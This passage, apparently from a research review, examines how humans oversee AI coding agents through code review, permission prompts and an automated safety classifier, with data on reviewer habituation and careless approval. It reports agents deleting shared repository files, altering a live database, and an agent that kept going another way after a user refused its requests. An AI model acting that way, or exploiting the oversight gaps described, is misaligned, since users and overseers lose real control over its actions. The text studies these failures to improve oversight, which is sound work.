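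Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same GitHub repositories to check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving agents' code about 10 percentage points more often.

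General leniency therefore does not explain the rise. However, this comparison pools all reviewers by month, because only 26 had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to follow individually. The human-written changes may also have become harder or worse over those months.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust. They may have approved more to keep up with a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated and looked less closely after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favor habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. The researchers think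 people who had merely come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as deeply.

This argument is weak, because reviewers often comment on things they want changed. If the code improved, someone who read every line as carefully as before would also comment less and approve more. Reviewers can also comment less, while reading just as carefully, because they have learned to give an agent one clear instruction instead of three. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written ones.

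### What the GitHub figures can support

The 14.5-point rise across the deciles is more than twice the 6.7-point difference between the halves, but it may partly reflect who did the reviewing. Yu and colleagues appear to have sorted all the reviews by their place in each person's sequence. If so, the first decile contains roughly the first three reviews by each of the 400 people, and the last four deciles come entirely from the busier half, since the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. If busy reviewers had always been more likely to approve, the approval rate would rise across the deciles even if no one's behavior changed.

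This may explain only a little of the gap, though. A steady rise of 14.5 points from the first decile to the last would make the two halves differ by about 8 points, close to the 6.7 reported. Much of the gap therefore comes from comparing the extremes instead of the halves. Comparing the halves is still safer, because the same people contribute equally to both.

These figures also count reviews, and a pull request can receive several. Duma and colleagues, who used the same collection, counted about two human reviews for each agent pull request that people reviewed. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of its three reviews is an approval, but if the agent gets the next one right and the reviewer approves it at once, its only review is an approval. Approvals could therefore have risen, and comments fallen, because agents needed fewer rounds of correction.

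The evidence also comes mostly from Copilot, the only agent with a clear rise in approvals. Approvals of its code rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimate for Devin was 3.8 points (−0.8 to 8.3). The estimates for Codex (1.8 points) and Cursor (−1.4) had very wide intervals because few people had reviewed their code repeatedly. The results for these three agents do not rule out a moderate rise.

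Among 108 people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose by about 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike. This suggests that the reviewers changed, because if one agent's improvement had caused the overall trend, approvals should have risen for that agent alone. But these averages rest on 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and almost none of them allow a direct comparison within the same person. All four agents also received updates during 2025, so they could have improved together.

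In a statistical model, each person's reviewing experience explained the rise, and the date did not. But a reviewer gains experience as time passes, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects well. Median pull request size stayed flat, which is some evidence that agents had not moved to simpler tasks, but size is a poor guide to the number of faults.

Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers for months, which few studies of AI review have done, and found that they became more approving. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality. They also did not check which faults reviewers caught, so the share of faults caught may have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

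### Coverage, depth and outcome

Three other datasets published in 2026 seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. *Coverage* is the share of changes that at least one person reviews. *Depth* is how closely the reviewer looks, which researchers usually estimate from comments. The *outcome* is whether faults get through. Yu and colleagues had evidence only on depth, and only for pull requests that someone had chosen to review.

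Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. They found that 61% had no review, AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing about 16%. Whether a person reviews a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

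**AI research projects.** Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether developers understand the code they accept. They studied 2,135 open-source repositories from organizations that do AI research, comparing the first three months of 2024, before agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-assisted code by the traces many tools leave, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Some tools leave no trace, so the code without traces also includes some written by AI.

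People reviewed about the same share of merged pull requests without signs of AI in early 2024 (77% to 78%) as in June 2026 (79%). In June 2026, they reviewed 71% of AI-assisted ones, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors.

Inline comments per thousand lines fell much more, to 46% of the early-2024 level for code without signs of AI and 36% for AI-assisted code. However, pull requests had grown longer. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened to each reviewed pull request:

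| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no sign of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Inline comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Inline comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and the rest of the decline in comments per line came from changes getting larger. Reviewers left as many comments on AI-assisted pull requests as on others, but the AI-assisted ones were longer. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers may sensibly skip. The drop to 36% therefore exaggerates any loss of attention, though reviewers left fewer comments even as changes grew by at least two-thirds.

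Review coverage was much lower for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the period, however, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so most of the fall seems to come from new or previously inactive projects. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and did not check how many used AI.

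Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' code became more common in open-source projects. They studied the histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories in which both agents and people had opened pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this trend is the opposite of the habituation reported by Yu and colleagues.

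From the start, the typical project merged almost nothing without review, so a minority of projects must account for most of the improvement. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. If mistakes in tests matter less, this could be calibrated reliance, meaning that reviewers chose sensibly what to read.

A pull request also counted as reviewed if only its own author had looked at it. For an agent's pull request, that was usually the person who had told the agent what to do. Over the whole period, 40% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of human-written ones were reviewed only by their author. If the agent is considered the author, that person provides an independent check, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is considered only a tool, the person is checking their own work, and agents' code gets much less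 independent review than human-written code.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled around 90% of them as AI-authored.

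The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote comments on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later. Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a written comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%.

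Even so, the proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but the likelihood that they would open a new feature rose by almost the same amount, apparently because they were busier overall.

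These are the only figures on outcomes in the four datasets, and they are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't show that reviewers caught as many faults as before, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and may patch it instead. The figures also leave out undiscovered security holes and code that works but has become hard to maintain.

| Dataset | Changes that people reviewed | Evidence on depth | Evidence on outcomes |
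|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | None | Inline comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79 | None |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Stable at just under 80% without signs of AI; 71% if AI-assisted | Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged code: from under half to about 88% | Half of agents' pull requests had no review comments | None |
| He and colleagues | Fell from 89% to 68% | Pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% | Share of reversed changes did not rise |

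These results are compatible. Some open-source projects had been merging agents' changes unread and then began to review them, so coverage rose from a low base. The company started with people reviewing almost everything and then gave part of the work to AI reviewers, so coverage fell. In the company and the AI research projects, people had more code to review and commented on less of it. Neither trend is enough to work out how many faults reached users, because the agents may have made fewer mistakes and the AI reviewers may have caught some that people missed.

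Timing may also explain part of the apparent conflict over habituation. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample had only just begun reviewing more of the agents' code. Reviewing more code can also raise the approval rate by itself. When a project starts reviewing simple changes that it used to merge unread, its reviewers see more code that deserves approval.

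### Workload as a rival explanation

As with clinical alerts, a shallow review can result from habituation or from overload. An overloaded reviewer would read more carefully as soon as the queue shrank, but a habituated one would not.

Evidence suggests that workloads have grown. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated contributions to open-source projects, based partly on the histories of 294 repositories, which reported increasing pressure from contributions. At the company that set the doubling target, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

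The company's median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had reached a limit on how much careful review they could do. Habituation could produce the same pattern, but only if each reviewer's growing carelessness happened to cancel out the growth in pull requests.

He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to be reviewed by a human. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. If reviewers had become habituated to AI code in particular, they should have reviewed it less closely. However, so few pull requests lacked the AI label by the end that those left may have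 been unusual, which weakens the comparison.

Similarly, in the AI research projects, comments per pull request fell just as much for code without signs of AI as for AI-assisted code, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time in general. But the code without signs of AI may include some undetected AI code, which could hide a difference.

An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code, but they do not suggest that people were approving agents' changes with little checking.

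Yu and colleagues' own results are harder to explain by workload alone. The wait for a review more than tripled, which suggests a growing backlog, but reviewers whose waits grew were not clearly more likely to approve. Overloaded reviewers would probably also have approved more human-written code, but approvals of that code fell in the same repositories. The change therefore seems specific to agents' code, and either better code or habituation could explain it.

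Programmers often say that reviewers with too much code to check look at each change less closely. This was the most common account that Agarwal and colleagues found when they used AI to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and built a theory from what people wrote. One writer said that engineers reviewing 200 AI-generated pull requests in a single work cycle are "skimming, not reading".

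Other writers described effects that don't depend on time pressure. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, which can make reviewers less careful from the first day. But reviewers who regard an agent as an overconfident junior colleague say they read every line. Agarwal and colleagues treat these accounts as hypotheses to test, since people who write online about AI tools may not be typical.

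Researchers could separate workload from habituation by comparing how well the same reviewers catch errors of known difficulty in busy and quiet weeks, but none of the four datasets allows this test. Workload would be the more likely cause if reviewers caught fewer errors only when their queues were long, while habituation or deskilling would be more likely if they caught fewer after hundreds of reviews even when they had plenty of time.

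### When an AI reviews the code first

Companies can try to reduce their reviewers' workload by having an AI review each change first. The human reviewer then has to judge both the AI-written code and the AI's review of it.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some starting from an AI-generated review. Those who had the AI's review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which seems to summarize the same experiment, adds that developers with the AI's review found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

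This resembles automation bias, so it is not evidence that people get worse over months. But review depth could fall abruptly when a company introduces AI review, even if its reviewers haven't lost interest or taken on more work. Before-and-after figures like the company's cannot show whether a decline came from this effect or from habituation.

AI review may also add to the queue of pull requests. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, people opened about 8% more pull requests and automated accounts opened about 5% more, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). The increase from people was largest in the first month, while the increase from automated accounts kept growing.

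Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam described his colleagues as increasingly dependent on AI models and as losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of the work. One person's account cannot show how common this is, but a lighter workload or a break would not necessarily reverse such a loss of skill and motivation.

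## Users approving the actions of coding agents

Reviewing a pull request can catch faulty code before anyone uses it, but a coding agent can also do damage while it is still working, for example by deleting the wrong folder or posting a password on a public website. Many coding agents therefore show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about similar commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log of what can go wrong. One agent misread an instruction and deleted parts of a shared code repository, and another tried to alter a live database.

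### Approving an action and reviewing code

A permission prompt interrupts the user during a task and shows a command that has not run yet, so the user has to predict what it will do. A code reviewer examines a finished change, can take time over it, and can usually undo it later.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt with too little information was part of the problem. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Of the incidents with a clear outcome, 40% led to permanent loss of some or all of the data. Some harmful actions, such as reading a file of passwords and sending the contents elsewhere, leave no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss them.

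Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

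The 61% includes anyone who was lax about even one of seven kinds of action, so most careful code reviewers may still check most prompts. Across all respondents, 21% often approved the reading of secret files without close review, and 36% did the same for access to the internet or outside services.

### Security warnings before AI agents

Research showing that people ignore security prompts long predates coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which few phone users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that apps requested at installation. It also cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. A person can therefore ignore a dialog the first time it appears because it looks like many others. But Hossain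 and colleagues note that design strongly affects how well warnings work.

*The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, one using brain scans, on how habituation spreads from one kind of message to another. People used to ordinary notifications may also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. This problem is probably worse with coding agents, because the prompt for a dangerous command usually looks just like the harmless prompts before it.

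No public study appears to have followed the same coding agent users for weeks, the way Vance and colleagues followed phone users in their app-store experiment.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user sees far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

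The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

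The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also make it possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

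Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

### What the experiment can support

The decline from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so the decline explains only a small part of their failures. Some testers may already have got used to such prompts in earlier work, or within the first few prompts of the session, given how quickly Anderson and colleagues saw the brain's response to warnings fall.

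The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate how much people changed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have got there because they clicked quickly. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the other half are hasty and catch 5% throughout. Early in the session, the whole group catches 17%. If only the hasty half reach 50 prompts, the late catch rate is 5%, although nobody has become less careful.

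The researchers could rule this out by placing the dangerous command at a random position and comparing only testers who answered at least 50 prompts in total. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose the command's position, or report how many testers saw it early and how many saw it late.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People who assume that nothing in a test environment matters may approve commands they would refuse at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment.

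The catch rate on real projects could therefore be higher than 13.6%. It could also be lower, because real users see far more prompts than the testers did in one session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The experiment cannot show whether months of such use make people less careful or teach them which prompts matter.

The results also omit how often testers refused harmless commands, so they don't show whether testers became worse at recognizing danger or more reluctant to object. It is also unclear how many testers had the expertise to recognize the danger. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers.

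People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Thirty-four people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, approving or refusing each of its 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

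Yan's participants saw an unwanted action every two or three prompts, described in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. People generally detect more faults when faults are common, so the two results are compatible. The studies also tested different kinds of action. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, probably because they found the call helpful. Few people would find a clearly dangerous command helpful.

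### The company's case and outside comment

Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to replace manual approval. It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. It also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it prevented no harm.

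Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that people who must constantly click "OK" will not keep a system safe, and that the classifier is an improvement. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed more than Anthropic had reported.

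In an earlier post, the company was more cautious about what the classifier could replace. The version described there missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company called the switch arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action. Employees had refused the action in some of the 52 cases, so people do catch some dangerous actions on real projects.

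### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August article. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them. But if only one prompt in a thousand were for a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's earlier post reported a rate of 93%, but the increase since then doesn't necessarily mean that users have become less careful.

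Users are much more willing to reject plans. Claude Code can describe its plan for a task and ask for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. The contrast suggests that the form of a request affects how people respond. A plan appears at a natural pause, before the user has moved on to something else, and describes the work in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. A permission prompt often shows a single technical command, and another may follow seconds later.

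However, some of the difference may be unrelated to attention. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a request to run the project's tests, because two sensible developers can prefer different ways to build a feature. Users may also reject a plan as a way to ask for changes. The 39% rejection rate shows that users often read plans and object to them, but it doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans they catch.

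Hossain and colleagues directly tested the form of the approval request. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

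Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
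| The same facts, organized to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the last kind of prompt, which gave better information, people were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones than with the first (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and readier to object (the criterion, c, fell from about 0.75 to 0.19). Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganizing the same facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference in unsafe approvals ranges from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4.

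Volunteers who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Habituation is an unlikely explanation, because they had only 12 decisions to make and half the requests were unsafe. A company that measured only this catch rate could mistake a lack of information for fatigue. Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the failures of Anthropic's testers, because the dangerous commands in that test were supposed to be obvious.

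Better information also takes time to read. A hundred prompts a day, at 33 seconds each, would take 55 minutes. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

### Standing permissions

Many users avoid prompts by approving actions in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any command that ran a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

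Rules that let an agent act without asking should make the approval rate harder to interpret, because they remove the prompts that users would have approved anyway. They also remove the user's chance to notice an unusual request. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. This does not show how risky such permissions are, since people rarely post about a session in which nothing went wrong. A standing permission can be sensible, for instance when the agent works on a disposable copy of a project.

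Anthropic's data show how common such permissions are, but not why people grant them. Yan asked another 35 participants to set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the important decisions during the simulated day.

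Participants with rules received about 11 prompts on average, while those without rules received 18. Yet the group with rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions that appeared in their prompts, compared with 40% in the group without. If too many prompts were the main cause of careless approval, the group that received fewer prompts should have approved a smaller share.

The comparison is imperfect. Some participants had forbidden a kind of action outright and so never saw prompts for it, which may have removed some of the people most likely to refuse. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will examine each prompt more closely just because they see fewer of them.

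### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

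One reading is that people gradually withdraw their oversight. They stop checking actions in advance, and most turns then finish without intervention. Even users watching for dangerous actions might be too late to stop them, since an agent can delete a folder faster than a person can read the command.

Anthropic instead favors the interpretation that experienced users switch to selective monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A developer who watches the overall direction may notice a serious misunderstanding that someone approving one command at a time would miss. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter article, similarly describes the data as more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

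The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence of closer monitoring. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. A user who switches to automatic approval can stop it partway only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if that user intervened less often overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

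Developers do keep watching agents, but mostly to get the work they want. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

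Experience may not have caused either trend. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. The default settings also made new users approve actions by hand until they learned how to change them.

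Some of the withdrawal may be calibrated reliance, with users intervening less because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an agent that completes more tasks may still occasionally take a harmful action, and the study did not measure how often users caught such actions.

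### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines. But an interviewee who had read horror stories about agents had become more cautious.

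In the same survey, 77% of developers said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Checking selectively would be sensible when most prompts are harmless, but it works only if users read enough of each prompt to recognize the ones that need more care. Someone who clicks before reading the command will treat a dangerous request like any other, even if they meant to check such requests carefully.

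Knowing about the dangers does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. It may exist because developers who approve freely run into more problems, rather than because knowing about problems makes them careless. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers, for six of the seven kinds of action.

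All these answers are self-reported. People who click without reading may not realize how often they do it, and people with strong opinions about permission prompts may be more likely to answer a survey about them.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Some proposed tools learn from past decisions and stop asking about actions that a user has usually approved. If the user approved them out of fatigue, such a tool would permanently allow actions that the user had not considered carefully.

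A refusal can also be hard to interpret. One developer who was interviewed refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach still respected the limits they had tried to set. A log of permission decisions would record each refusal as a success for human oversight, even if the agent later achieved the same effect in a way that needed no approval.

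## How trust in AI assistants changes with use

Trust is an attitude, which people describe in surveys and interviews. Reliance is whether they use an AI system's output, and verification is whether they check the output first. A developer who approves an agent's command without reading it may trust the agent, or may just want to dismiss the prompt. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system because that is easier than observing whether they check its work.

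People can rely on an AI assistant without trusting it, or trust it and still check its work. A clerk with a heavy quota may send AI-drafted letters unread despite distrusting them, while a colleague who trusts the drafts may check every sum because the company requires it. Automatic approval is more common among experienced Claude Code users, which shows that they rely on the system more, but their trust may or may not have grown.

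### Does more trust mean less checking?

Trust seems to affect how much people rely on an AI, at least over a short series of decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI was wrong and doctors had first chosen a different answer, they switched to the AI's answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But doctors with low trust also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions, 68% compared with 40% for the rest.

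These doctors could check a suggestion only by rethinking the case, whereas chatbot users can look things up. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. Two-thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and just over a third agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers. Responses to the two statements were practically uncorrelated (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that frequent users check routinely, whether or not they trust the chatbot.

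The result is less certain than it looks because it depends on one survey question about trust and one about checking. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04), so trusting users may check slightly less. The link was clearer among the Romanian hospital staff (−0.31), who had to estimate the share of AI outputs they checked. When asked about double-checking in general, people can more easily report what they intend to do instead of what they do.

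Both surveys compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show what happens as one person's trust grows. Conscientious people may check a lot, find few errors and so come to trust the system. They would then report both high trust and frequent checking, which could hide a tendency for each person to check less as their trust grows.

Checking can also be hard to interpret. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources that a human resources assistant showed with its answers. The paper warns against reading this as a measure of trust, and some employees may already have known the answer. One student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) checked AI answers against other AI responses, which could share the same mistake. Another looked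 up data and citations in authoritative sources despite little confidence in their own ability to evaluate them.

### Ten days with Copilot

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) went somewhat beyond a single session in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveying 71 advanced computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot.

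The students rated their trust at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture. The instructor explained how tools like Copilot work, showed examples of correct and incorrect code the tools had produced, and set a short exercise with Copilot. The students then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines using Copilot, and rated their trust again.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
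|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Each row describes the change since the previous survey, so the 36.6% whose trust fell during the project did not necessarily end with less trust than they started with. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale, though changes this small could be due to chance. The students' opinions diverged with longer use. Of those whose trust had risen after the lecture, nearly half gained more trust during the project and 40% lost some.

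The instructor may have contributed as much as the tool to the early rise in trust, since the students had used Copilot for only 13 minutes of the lecture. The project gave them more experience by which to judge it. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Some complained that Copilot could not find the right file to edit, a failure that is hard to overlook. More than a third of all the students said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do what it could not.

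Shah and colleagues chose not to measure trust by how much of Copilot's code students accepted, because acceptance is a behavior. Their results therefore do not show whether the students who came to trust Copilot more also checked its code less.

### Six months of problem-solving

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. Each time, participants described how they used AI and attempted four math problems, which ranged from a simple percentage to maximizing profit under constraints.

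| | First wave (21 people) | Second wave (36) | Third wave (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Rating of AI's reliability, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
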